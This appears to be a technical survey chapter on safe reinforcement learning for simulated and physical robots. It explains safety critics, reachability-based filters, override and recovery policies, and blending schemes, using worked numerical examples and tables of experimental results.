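All the experiments took place in simulation. In a navigation task, the direct route to the goal crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and SQRL fell in on 1% of attempts during learning. With SQRL, a four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4, falling about 5% of the time. The same learning algorithm without a critic fell about three times as often. In the hardest task, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any method it was compared with, but the unconstrained learner performed the task better.

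A lower threshold made the agent more cautious. In the navigation task with added noise, the agent went around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and between the pits at 0.2.

The main reported failure rates cover only the second phase. SQRL moves many of the failures into pre-training rather than preventing them, which helps if failures there do little harm.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the discounted probability of failure stays within the threshold throughout the second phase. The proof requires a perfectly accurate critic, pre-training data that cover every state and action the robot will later meet, and a safe action in every safe state. It also assumes that any action that can lead directly to a failure state does so with probability above the threshold. The proof therefore doesn't cover the 0.01 risks in the earlier example, which add up unnoticed.

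The program also departs from the theory in how it computes the critic's targets. The proof concerns a critic of the combined policy, but the program draws a′ from the task policy without overrides. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that early in training the critic rates almost every action as dangerous, so a filter based on its scores would reject most of the safe actions too. At the fork, their program would therefore produce 0.081 instead of 0. As long as the task policy is riskier than the combined policy, the critic will overestimate the danger.

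SQRL is now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration that a critic from one task can protect the learning of another.

### Predicting the worst margin

A yes-or-no failure signal wastes information. A vehicle that stops 10 centimetres from a wall and one that stops 10 metres away both get a 0. Reachability critics use a margin function g(s) instead, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failure states. For the vehicle, g can be the distance to the wall, with distances beyond the wall counted as negative. The value of a run is its smallest margin, and the value of a state is the best such minimum that any policy can achieve from there:

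V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

The vehicle from earlier sections can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. If it brakes fully from x metres away from the wall at v metres per second, the value V = x − v²/2 is the distance it will have to spare when it stops. At 20 metres and 4 metres per second, the value is 12. At 8 metres and 5 metres per second, it is −4.5, so the vehicle needs another 4.5 metres to stop. The states with a value of zero or more form the safe set, and a filter only has to block actions that lead to negative values.

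This quantity comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that computes safe sets exactly. The standard solvers work on a grid, and the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning can approximate the answer, but the equation above is a problematic training target because it has false solutions. If the network initially assigns every state a value of −100, and no real margin is that low, then the minimum is always −100 and the network never changes.

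Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a new kind of discounting:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. Part of each target is now the actual margin, which pulls a bad starting guess towards the truth. The update is a contraction, meaning that each full round of updates shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous size. It therefore has only one solution, which approaches the exact value as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against exact solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Oh and colleagues report that researchers have since applied neural versions to walking robots, air traffic control and high-speed car racing.

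However, discounting can make a doomed state look safe. With one-second steps, the doomed vehicle at 8 metres and 5 metres per second has a discounted value of about −2.0 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.8 the value is +0.1, so a filter that blocks only negative values would treat the vehicle as safe. Programs therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticises some earlier discounted versions for changing what the value means, and proposes a contracting update that keeps the boundary of the computed set in the right place.

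A critic that averages over random outcomes can approve a dangerous action. Suppose the margin at the fork is +1 on safe ground and −1 after a fall, and the ledge carries a 10% chance of a fall that destroys the robot. The ledge's average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is well above zero, so the filter allows it. The usual remedy is to treat disturbances as the moves of an opponent and take the worst outcome, which gives the ledge −1. A reachability critic that does this suits designers who want no failures at all under a bounded set of disturbances. It doesn't suit designers who are willing to accept a 1% risk, because it gives no probabilities.

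The equation assumes that the machine will make the best possible escape after the current action. In a failure-probability critic, that assumption let the machine take the same permitted risk repeatedly. Here the assumption is harmless if the critic is exact and covers the worst case, because every allowed action then leaves the machine in the safe set with no remaining risk.

### Reachability critics in 2026

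In large systems, learning one step at a time can be too slow. If a robot falls 50 steps after a stumble, the warning must pass back through 50 sets of targets, and errors in the network can distort it along the way. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, look further ahead in the recorded data. For each state, their program draws a random number of steps, averaging 100 in the main version, and takes the worst safety signal recorded over that stretch. It then uses the network's estimate of what comes after, but less often for longer stretches.

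The tests used a simulated humanoid with 37 joints, which was pushed off balance, walked over rough ground or pelted with balls. The most important measure for a filter is the share of states the critic rated as safe among those from which the robot later broke a safety limit.

| Simulated test | One-step discounted critic | Multi-step critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 49% | 0.2% |
| Rough ground | 60% | 6% |
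| Moving obstacles | 60% | 6% |

Training lasted only 2,000 gradient steps, so the one-step critic might catch up with more training. The problem is also easier because the critic evaluates a fixed walking policy, predicting only whether that policy will lead to danger. Chen and colleagues did not connect the critic to an override. A filter would also need to determine whether some other policy could rescue the robot.

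Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, address the harder case in which the safety critic evaluates a policy that is still being learned. A second value function, for the task, counts future reward only up to a cap set by the safety critic. The policy follows this capped value, so a single policy handles both safety and the task, and nothing needs to override it. The circular definition returns, because the critic depends on the policy it reshapes. Rao and colleagues handle this by updating the safety critic much faster than the task value, so that the policy barely changes while the critic catches up.

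The method provably converges for problems with finitely many states and actions, under further assumptions that include a starting point close to a safe solution. In 11 simulated control tasks with a disturbance working against the robot, the neural version had almost no violations. A conventional safety filter was nearly as safe but earned less reward in ten of the 11. The cap is difficult to use in practice because it compares reward with a safety margin, and the two have no common unit. In theory, the margin should be multiplied by a very large number, but this can make training unstable, so someone has to tune the multiplier by hand.

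### Ordinary Q-learning with a special reward

Reachability critics require changes to the learning algorithm. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) mainly changes the reward instead, so that the filter can work with standard Q-learning, the common method of estimating the return from each action.

Their safety learner earns between 0 and 1 at every step outside the failure region, with more for being further away, and receives a large penalty for entering it. Discounting again causes a problem, because it shrinks penalties that are many steps away. With γ = 0.9, a run that stays safe forever can earn at most 10. Consider a state from which the machine is certain to fail after 20 more steps. It can collect up to 8.8 in reward before failing, while discounting reduces a penalty of 10 to 1.2. The state's value can therefore be as high as 7.6, which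 makes it look safe even though failure is unavoidable.

The solution is to make the penalty grow with time. The penalty for a failure at step t is 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), or about 82 in this example. Discounting brings it back to 10, which is more than any reward the machine could have collected, and the value of the doomed state falls to −1.2. Safe states then have positive values and doomed states negative ones. The filter executes the proposed action if its value is above zero, and otherwise the action with the highest value. Sue and colleagues prove that with exact values and predictable dynamics, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there.

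The task policy and the safety learner can train at the same time on the same experience, each with its own reward and its own data store. The safety learner stops storing data once the machine enters the failure region, so Sue and colleagues add a term to its training loss that teaches it that failure states have low value. Once trained, the safety filter can also protect a different task policy.

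The main simulated test used a car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle to reach a goal. Without a filter, the task policy completed fewer than 2% of episodes safely. With the filter, all episodes were safe, and the average return of 7.1 was the highest among the methods that had no failures. A Lagrangian method scored 2.8 and a simple penalty scored −2.1, though the results varied considerably between training runs. The unfiltered policy scored 46, mostly by driving through the obstacle. The filter also kept three of four unfamiliar policies safe in every episode, including one that acted at random, and kept the fourth safe in 98.8% of episodes.

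Sue and colleagues got these results with a threshold of about 67, which they found by search, instead of the theoretical value of zero. Learned values are never exact, and a higher threshold leaves more room for error. They also warn that the machine can get stuck when the task and safety conflict strongly, because neither policy accounts for the other's goal.

### Labels, margins and simulators

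*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores success instead of failure. Its critic estimates the discounted chance of reaching a designated base set without first breaking a constraint. Discounting makes a failure critic underestimate distant dangers, whereas it makes this critic underestimate the chance of reaching a distant base, so its errors from discounting are on the cautious side. With a discount factor of 0.9, a base that the machine is certain to reach in 20 steps scores only 0.12.

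| Critic | The designer supplies | The data must include | The score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability (Srinivasan and colleagues) | a yes-or-no failure label | failures | discounted chance of failing |
| Reachability (Fisac and colleagues) | a margin for every state | states on both sides of the safe set's boundary | worst future margin |
| Q-learning filter (Sue and colleagues) | distance to the failure region, and the time | entries into the failure region | positive if safe, negative if doomed |
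| Safe arrival (*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*) | a base set and the constraints | safe arrivals at the base | discounted chance of arriving |

A failure label is easier to obtain than a continuous safety margin. For a car near a wall, the margin is the distance to the wall, but how to measure how close a hand is to dropping a cube is much less obvious. Rao and colleagues list the need for a continuous margin and full knowledge of the state among the limits of their method. When a good margin is available, the critic can learn from a near miss that a manoeuvre was risky, even though no failure occurred.

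None of these critics formally requires a model, but most of the experiments relied on a simulator because learning takes a lot of data, some of which must include failures. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes how hard it is to guarantee safety when a robot has only a limited number of attempts. A simulator is itself a model, so its errors carry over into the critic.

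Two of the projects measured this on hardware. When Chen and colleagues applied their humanoid critic to recordings from a real robot, the share of doomed states it rated as safe rose from 0.2% to 20% on flat ground, and from 6% to 31% with balls flying at the robot. Looking far ahead also helped less on flat ground, where the critic depended on noisy readings from the robot's body.

Sue and colleagues tested their filter on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats the metal coils inside it. The limb was supposed to stay within 30 degrees, but the best simulator they could learn from data was off by about 15. The filter kept the limb within that limit only after they raised the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

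## What takes control, and at which moments?

When a shield or a safety critic rejects an action, the machine still has to do something at that moment. Suppose a robot walking beside a drop must stay at least 50 centimetres away from it. The robot has reached that limit, and the task policy proposes a diagonal step, 10 centimetres forwards and 10 centimetres towards the drop. The shield or critic rejects the step, and the designer has four main options for replacing it.

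| Replacement | The robot's step | What it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed backup | stops | a manoeuvre with known safety | progress, even when a better safe action exists |
| Nearest safe action (projection) | 10 cm forwards | a description of the safe actions, and an optimisation at each step | escapes that differ greatly from the proposal |
| Learned recovery policy | probably 10 cm away from the drop | data that include failures | formal guarantees, and progress during the recovery |
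| Planner | first step of the best safe route it finds | a model that predicts several steps ahead | computing time |

SQRL draws several actions from the task policy, which takes less computation but works only if the policy sometimes produces a safe action.

### The nearest safe action

Projection executes the safe action a′ closest to the proposed action a, meaning the one that minimises ‖a′ − a‖². When the robot is at its limit, the safe steps are those that take it no closer to the drop. The safe step closest to the proposed diagonal one keeps the forward movement and removes the sideways movement.

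Engineers often define the safe actions with a control barrier function h(s), which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. A typical requirement is h(s′) ≥ 0.9 · h(s), so no step may use up more than a tenth of the remaining margin. If h is the robot's distance beyond the 50-centimetre limit, a robot with 100 centimetres to spare may move up to 10 centimetres closer, and one with 20 to spare may move only 2. The correction therefore begins well before the limit and grows gradually as the robot approaches it.

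The function has to suit the machine. For the braking vehicle in earlier sections, the spare stopping distance, x − v²/2, works because full braking keeps it constant. The distance to the wall, x, doesn't work because a fast vehicle may have no action that meets the requirement.

The nearest safe action is not always useful. If a vehicle is heading straight for a wall, the safe action closest to driving on is to drive more slowly. Repeated projections leave it stopped in front of a wall it could have steered around. Projection also requires solving an optimisation problem at each step, and it can block the gradients the task policy learns from.

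### Two policies and one critic

Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, needs no description of the safe actions.

Recovery RL first trains its safety critic and recovery policy on stored examples of failure, which don't have to show the task being done well. To collect these examples for the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with a gripper, they guided the gripper towards a block and added random noise to its movements when it got close, so that it often knocked something over.

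The task policy then starts to learn. At each step, if the proposed action's risk score exceeds the threshold ε, the recovery policy acts instead. The program then stores two records of the step. The task policy's record contains the proposed action and the reward. The record for the critic and the recovery policy contains the executed action and a label that marks whether the state is a failure. The program updates all three on their stored data before the next step.

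To guard against underestimating risk, the program trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate. Both copies estimate the risk of the combined policy, including the overrides. SQRL's theory also calls for this, but its program does not do it.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the recovery policy. The model-free version is a network trained to choose actions with the lowest risk scores. The model-based version learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It simulates many sequences of 5 to 15 actions, adds up the risk scores along each one, and executes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total.

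### Successes for each failure

The tests covered six simulated domains, with 10 random seeds for each method. Three were navigation tasks on a flat plane, and a fourth was a maze in which the agent received only images as input. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any blocks, and in one of these a second arm swept back and forth through the workspace. Thananjeyan and colleagues also ran three seeds on a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate cable-driven arms. Using camera images, the robot had to bring the tip of an arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching the surrounding obstacles.

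The score is the number of successes during training divided by the number of failures, with 1 added to each to avoid division by zero. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot, as noted in the first section.

When failures are rare, a single one can change this ratio greatly. A learner with 99 successes and no failures scores 100, and one failure halves that. The ratio also favours caution, since 19 successes without a failure score the same as 99 successes with four. In the gripper task with the moving arm, Recovery RL had a better ratio than the most successful alternative but fewer successes. In the other five domains its success rate was comparable or higher, so caution alone doesn't explain its lead.

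The data on past failures also doesn't fully explain the gain, because the comparison methods that use a safety critic all received the same data and pre-trained their critics on it. The simple reward penalty did not use the data. The threefold gain on the surgical robot is a weaker result than the simulated ones, because the only comparisons there were with an unconstrained learner and a Lagrangian method.

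The model-free version did well in all the navigation tasks, but not nearly as well as the model-based version in the gripper tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic. They also tuned the two versions separately, which may have contributed to the gap in the task without the moving arm. With the discount factors and thresholds chosen for that task, the model-based version reacts to a failure that is certain to happen up to six steps ahead, and the model-free version only up to four.

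Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which policy was in control when failures occurred. In the gripper task without the moving arm, the recovery policy had already taken over in 95% of failures with the model-free version and 98% with the model-based one. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy either chose bad actions or took over too late. On the surgical robot the figure was 0%, so the critic had missed all of those failures. A better recovery policy might therefore have helped in the gripper task, but not on the surgical robot. They suggest that a system with a good critic and a poor recovery policy could call a human instead.

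In the gripper task, performance fell sharply without pre-training, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were pre-trained and then stopped learning. The amount of pre-training data mattered less. All the methods with a critic had 20,000 transitions (recorded steps) for this task, but Recovery RL still did well with 1,000 and got significantly worse only below that. Of the 20,000 transitions, 363 contained a failure. If the smaller set had the same proportion, about 18 examples of a toppled block were enough. Collecting such examples still requires causing failures, which is easy with blocks but much harder with cars.

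### A replacement that also serves the task

Neither a recovery policy that only minimises risk nor braking, the usual backup in model predictive shielding, is designed to make progress towards the goal. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* measures the lost return as recovery regret. In each state where the backup takes over, the regret is the best achievable return minus the return from taking the backup's action once and acting optimally afterwards. The overall regret is the average over the states that the system visits. At the fork from the first section, counting only the safe routes, a backup that takes the path instead of the bridge has a regret of 2.

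Banerjee and colleagues keep the braking policy but use it mainly as a test. When the shield rejects an action, a planner searches for the sequence of actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ · Q(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is the task policy's own estimate of the return after the plan ends. Every state in the plan must be one from which braking would still keep the machine safe. The shield executes the first action and repeats the whole check at the next step. If the planner finds nothing, the machine brakes. The safety argument for ordinary model predictive shielding therefore still holds.

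The planner and the task policy can improve each other. The planner looks only a few steps ahead and relies on Q for the rest. The task policy learns from the planner's actions and receives a large penalty whenever its proposal triggers the shield. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with an ideal planner and unlimited search, the regret is at most of order γⁿ for a horizon of n steps. This bound falls exponentially with n, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, five steps reduce it by only about 5%.

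The tests covered 13 simulated tasks with five seeds each. In the five tasks with a fixed environment, neither the planner-based shield nor the ordinary one had to intervene by the end. The other eight had moving obstacles. In the hardest of these, the goal lay inside two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening.

| | Braking backup | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per episode, average of the eight moving-obstacle tasks | 90 | 21 |
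| Return, average of the same tasks | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Overrides per episode, thick double walls, agent free to accelerate in any direction | 240 | 24 |
| Return on that task | −0.9 | 13.0 |

These averages come from the results for each task. The paper's text gives slightly different averages for the overrides, 124.1 and 24.7, but the conclusion is the same.

A poor replacement action can obstruct a good task policy, as happened with the thick walls. With the ordinary shield, the backup pushed the agent away from the first opening whenever it tried to pass, and by the end of training most runs couldn't get past the first wall. In many of the moving-obstacle tasks, overrides became more frequent during training because the task policy explored less and headed more directly for the goal.

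The planner needs a perfect, deterministic model of the environment, including moving obstacles. With a horizon of five steps, each planned step took an average of 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 metres per second travels 12 metres. Banerjee and colleagues point out that their code is unoptimised and runs on a single processor core, but the computation needed for a thorough search grows exponentially with the horizon. The method stopped working when they reduced the horizon to a single step.

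### Charging for each override

Recovery RL steps in whenever the risk score exceeds ε, and an override costs the safety policy nothing. Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, put a price on it. They describe the arrangement as a game between a task agent and a safety agent, each with its own objective. If aₜ is the executed action and Iₜ is 1 at an override and 0 otherwise, then

- the task agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ);
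- the safety agent maximises the expected sum of γᵗ · [−L(sₜ, aₜ) − c · Iₜ].

R is the task reward, L is the penalty for a safety violation, and c is a fixed positive penalty for each override. The safety agent's objective does not include the task reward, so only c stops it from taking over permanently.

The condition for stepping in follows from the safety agent's objective. Let C(a) be the expected cost of executing action a now, including all later violations and charges. The safety agent should override a proposal a with its own action b when

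C(a) − C(b) ≥ c.

The override has to prevent at least as much expected harm as c, the penalty for overriding. If a fall at the fork counts as a harm of 1, then the expected harm C is 0.1 for the ledge and 0 for the bridge, so the safety agent blocks the ledge as long as c is at most 0.1. Another method, advantage-based intervention, similarly compares the proposed action with the safety policy's own.

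For a single decision, a penalty of c for each override works like a risk threshold of c divided by the penalty for a failure. Over several steps the two rules differ. If an escape takes eight overrides, their penalties add up to about 8c, so the escape must prevent at least that much harm. A threshold doesn't depend on the number of overrides, so it allows a safety policy to intervene eight times where one early correction would have been enough. But the override penalty also means that the safety agent should not intervene when the danger is too small to justify it. The designer has to decide how many overrides one failure is worth, which is hard in much the same way as choosing a penalty in an ordinary reward.

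### What the convergence proof covers

Mguni and colleagues prove that a version of Q-learning finds the best rule for intervening, with probability 1, when it can store a separate value for every state and action. They extend the result to linear approximation, where each value is a weighted sum of fixed features. The error in the learned values is then at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error possible with those features. This factor is about 7 for γ = 0.99, the value used in the experiments.

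The proofs assume that the process is stationary and ergodic, so that long-run averages don't depend on where it started, and that rewards don't grow too fast. They also take the task policy as given, which suits one of the proposed uses, adding a safety agent to a finished policy. The theorems don't cover neural networks, or the case where both agents learn together and each changes the other's environment. Violations can also continue after convergence, because the best rule still allows a violation when the expected penalty for risking it is smaller than the penalty for preventing it.

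The program differs from the theory in two ways. First, comparing C(a) with C(b) while still learning both made training unstable, so Mguni and colleagues trained a third policy just to decide when to intervene. Second, the paper describes a safety agent that sees the proposed action before deciding, but in the published algorithm the decision depends only on the state. Such a switch can learn that the task policy usually does something dangerous in a certain state, but it can't let a safe proposal through and stop a dangerous one in that state.

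### Three tests of the charge

The first test used a network of one-way routes to check whether the safety agent could plan ahead. Reaching the goal earned 100, and each step carried a penalty of 5. The shortest path crossed an unsafe zone where each node had a 50% chance of a penalty of 100. The best safe route earned 70. With a penalty of 5 for each override, DESTA learned that route faster than the other methods, which tended to cross the unsafe zone.

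In Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags, a violation meant drifting beyond a fixed horizontal distance from the centre. The charge was 0.5. Over five seeds, DESTA had the lowest violation cost during training and evaluation, and the highest overall score.

Frozen Lake is a grid with several routes to a goal, which gave its reward of 100 only 70% of the time. Landing on a dangerous square carried a safety penalty of 10, and landing on a less serious unsafe square took 1 point off the reward. Each override carried a charge of 0.1, so ignoring discounting and later overrides, stepping in was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of landing on a dangerous square by at least 1 percentage point. DESTA solved the task faster than the other methods and with the lowest safety penalty. Over 1,000 training episodes, its overrides were concentrated near the start,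 where going down led towards danger and going right did not. The safety agent turned the learner right at the first step. The charge encourages early correction because an early override avoids a series of later ones.

Mguni and colleagues plot the Lunar Lander and Frozen Lake results as curves and give no final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. A larger gap in the evidence is that they compare their method only with ordinary learners and constrained or Lagrangian methods, none of which lets a separate policy take over. The experiments support having a safety agent, but they don't test whether penalizing overrides works better than a simple threshold.

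The framework also worked with task policies that Mguni and colleagues did not train alongside the safety agent. In the network of routes, they used a standard shortest-path algorithm as the task agent and trained only the safety agent. This did barely better than training both agents. They also added a safety agent to a policy that crossed the unsafe zone because it had learned from reward alone. The safety agent made the policy safe, and it still reached the goal.

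### Control that flickers

A filter with a single threshold can switch control between the two policies at almost every step, which engineers call chattering. Suppose the safety policy for the robot beside the drop moves it 10 centimetres away from the drop at each step. When the robot is 60 centimetres from the drop, the filter accepts the task policy's diagonal step, which brings the robot to 50. The filter rejects the next diagonal step, and the safety policy moves the robot back to 60. The robot zigzags along the drop, with control switching at every step. In a real machine, this switching wears out motors and valves, and it can shake a vehicle or its passengers.

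The standard remedy for frequent switching is hysteresis, which means using one threshold for taking control and a stricter one for giving it back. If the safety policy takes over at 50 centimetres and keeps control until the robot is 100 centimetres away, it moves the robot back five steps, and the task policy then moves it forward five. Control now changes hands only once every five steps, but the number of overrides doesn't fall. The safety policy is still in control half the time, and for most of that time the task policy's proposals would have been safe.

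A minimum dwell time does the same by making each policy keep control for a certain number of steps. Keeping the safety policy in control for longer is normally harmless, but keeping the task policy in control is dangerous unless the filter has checked the whole period in advance. The water tank shield made this kind of check before it let the valve open.

The penalty in DESTA does not directly prevent repeated switching between the policies, because it applies to each step under the safety agent's control and not to each handover. Apart from discounting, five overrides in a row incur the same total penalty as five overrides on alternate steps. A better replacement action can remove the cause of the switching. Projection would send the robot straight along the drop, 50 centimetres from the edge. It would still have to correct every proposal, but the path would be smooth.

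### Blending instead of switching

The newest of these approaches has no sudden switch. In Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, the executed action is a weighted average of the two policies' actions:

executed action = (1 − λ) · task action + λ · safety action.

Their method, AutoSafe, calculates the weight λ from a safety margin m, which runs from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at its boundary:

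λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

When the margin m is 1, the task policy has full control, and when m is 0, the safety policy does. The number p determines how sharply control shifts in between. With p = 2, the safety policy has a weight of 0.27 at a margin of 0.5 and 0.62 at a margin of 0.2. With p = 8, its weights at the same margins are 0.02 and 0.20, so the task policy keeps most of its control until much closer to the boundary. A small network, trained together with the task policy, sets p in each state.

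With blending, the robot can settle into a steady path beside the drop. The task policy's step moves it 10 centimetres towards the drop and the safety policy's step moves it 10 centimetres away, so these sideways movements cancel when λ is one half. If the margin falls from 1 at 150 centimetres from the drop to 0 at 50 centimetres, the robot walks parallel to the drop at a distance of about 78 centimetres when p = 2 and about 59 centimetres when p = 8. It moves forwards at half speed because the safety policy's step has no forward component.

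Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. If the task policy adds noise to its actions, blending multiplies the variance of that noise by (1 − λ)². At λ = 0.6, 16% of the variance is left. As a last resort, the program sets λ to 1 if its monitor detects an imminent violation.

Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a Simplex-style filter, which switches abruptly to the safety policy, and a projection filter based on a control barrier function. The table gives the average return over five seeds, with the number of violations in brackets.

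| Simulated task | Abrupt switching | Projection | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 385 (0) | 448 (44) | 478 (0) |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124 (0) | −143 (13) | −131 (0) |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 18 (50) | 132 (877) | 741 (0) |
| Walking a four-legged robot over rough ground | 1,881 (0.2) | 13 (17,502) | 2,015 (0) |

Only the quadrotor result clearly favours blending over switching. In the glucose task, switching did slightly better. With the four-legged robot, the gap of 134 is small relative to the standard deviations between seeds, which were 758 and 462. The projection filter's violations are weak evidence about projection in general, since a valid barrier function would have prevented them, but they suggest that a valid one is hard to find for a complicated machine.

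A separate cart-and-pole experiment tested what happens when the two policies conflict. The safety policy always steered the cart towards the centre of the track, while the task was to hold it at the centre, 10 centimetres away or 20 centimetres away. With abrupt switching and either off-centre target, overrides became less frequent for about 20,000 steps, then levelled off, and the task policy stopped improving. With blending, the safety policy's weight kept falling. The learned value of p was also higher for targets further from the centre, so AutoSafe relied less on the safety policy when the two policies conflicted more.

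Cao and colleagues then trained the method on a physical cart and pole, with a Raspberry Pi computer choosing actions 50 times a second. In three runs, the system stayed safe while its performance improved. The method ran on such a small computer because blending, unlike projection or planning, needs no optimisation at each step.

AutoSafe still needs engineers to supply a safety policy and a margin, both derived from a model of the machine. An inaccurate or overly cautious model can limit exploration and the performance the machine can reach. Because the weight depends on the state and not on the proposal, AutoSafe also alters proposals that were already safe.

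Averaging the two policies' actions can be dangerous. If a car can avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, and the policies choose opposite sides, an equal blend sends it straight ahead. The derivation of the weights excludes this case by assuming that the safety margin changes roughly linearly between the two actions. That assumption fails near an obstacle that the car can pass on either side, and the car then depends on the final rule, which gives the safety policy full control.

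## What does the task policy learn from an action it did not take?

Reinforcement learning works by matching actions with their results. When the safety critic overrides the task policy, the reward and next state come from the replacement action rather than the one the task policy proposed. The designer has to decide which of the two actions to pair with that result before the task policy can learn from the step.

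The learning program can store the outcome with the executed action or with the proposed action, as though the proposed action had produced it. It can also store the proposed action and subtract an override penalty from the reward. In the fork example from the first section, this choice determines whether the robot ever settles on taking the bridge.

### Three ways to record a blocked trip

Suppose the robot has made a few lucky trips along the ledge and rates it at 10. It has also tried the bridge and the path, which it correctly rates at 8 and 6. The designer then adds a filter that blocks the ledge and sends the robot down the path.

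If the program stores only executed actions, each blocked trip adds a record of the path with a reward of 6. These records are accurate, but none of them concerns the ledge, so its rating stays at 10. On every trip, the task policy proposes the ledge, the filter replaces it with the path, and the robot earns 6.

The error also spreads to earlier decisions. Q-learning values a state by its best-rated action, so the fork appears to be worth 10. Suppose there is no discounting, and an earlier junction leads either to the fork or to a safe tunnel with a reward of 9. The robot turns towards the fork because it expects 10, but collects only 6.

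If the program stores the proposed action, it records each blocked trip as a ledge trip with a reward of 6. The ledge's rating falls from 10 towards 6, the bridge becomes the best-rated route, and the task policy starts to propose the bridge. A rating of 6 is the correct value of proposing the ledge while this filter is in place, although it is wrong for the ledge itself.

When the task policy proposes the ledge, the filter sends the robot over the bridge instead. Proposing either route therefore earns 8, so the reward does not train the policy to stop proposing the ledge. This does no harm while the filter works. A penalty of 1 for each override lowers the reward for proposing the ledge to 7, below the 8 for proposing the bridge.

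| What the program stores after a block | Ledge's rating if the path replaces it | Ledge's rating if the bridge replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Executed action | 10 | 10 |
| Proposed action | 6 | 8 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty of 1 | 5 | 7 |

The bridge's rating is 8 in every case, so the robot reliably proposes it only when the ledge's rating is lower.

Storing executed actions can still work if the learner never consults its ratings of unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) proves that if the ratings of all safe actions are correct, the best safe policy is to take the highest-rated safe one. The robot would compare only the bridge and the path, so the ledge's false 10 would not affect its choice. The program also has to exclude unsafe actions when it calculates its learning targets, or the 10 will still affect the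 ratings at the earlier junction. A pre-shield makes this easy because it lists the safe actions.

If the robot first picks the best-rated action overall and the filter then replaces it with the nearest safe one, a step called projection, the result can be poor even when every rating is correct. Suppose the robot picks the ledge, and the path starts right beside it while the bridge starts further away. The filter then sends the robot along the path, which earns 6, instead of the bridge, which earns 8. Gros and colleagues conclude that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, and they recommend choosing among the safe actions directly.

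### Relabelling in Recovery RL

Recovery RL stores the proposal in the task policy's records, which Thananjeyan and colleagues call relabelling. The task policy then learns as if it were acting in an environment with different rules:

- if the filter accepts action a in state s, the next state follows P(s′ | s, a);
- if the filter rejects it, the next state follows P(s′ | s, b), where b is the recovery policy's action.

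With relabelling, the task policy learns in the filtered environment, where a rejected action is simply an action with a different effect. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, they found relabelling critical for good performance. They explain that without it, the task policy can keep proposing the same unsafe action because it never learns what follows from proposing it.

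The safety critic has to learn from the executed actions instead. Relabelled records would falsely show the robot taking the ledge many times without falling. If the critic learned from them, its risk score for the ledge would drop towards zero, and the filter would start to allow the robot onto it.

Relabelled records can also go out of date. Suppose an inaccurate critic blocks the bridge early in training and sends the robot down the path, so 50 records pair the bridge with a reward of 6. When the critic improves, the filter starts to allow the bridge, and the next 50 records pair it with a reward of 8. A learner that weights all 100 records equally rates the bridge at 7.

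### Credit, punishment and ranked proposals

A program can also learn about both actions from a single override. In Alshiekh and colleagues' post-shield, the learner always updates its rating of the executed action with the real reward. They offer two options for the rejected action, which can receive either a fixed negative reward or the same reward as the executed action. If the shield replaces the ledge with the path, the ledge might receive −1 under the first option and would receive 6 under the second. Neither option guarantees that the final policy stops proposing unsafe actions, so they keep the shield active after training.

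A learner that ranks several actions has some influence over which one replaces an unsafe first choice. At the fork, a robot that ranks the ledge first and the bridge second gets the bridge, while a robot that proposes only the ledge gets the safe route that the shield's designer chose in advance.

In the test of these options on a 15×9 grid, described in the second section, only a three-action ranking without a penalty led to the best path. The ranking probably helped because it steers the replacements towards actions the learner already rates highly.

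The harm from the penalty is harder to explain. In Q-learning with a separate rating for each state and action, a penalty lowers only the ratings of rejected actions, so the best path should remain the best. Alshiekh and colleagues offer no explanation and don't say how many training runs their curves represent. The penalised learners may have needed more training. A single grid is also weak evidence against penalties.

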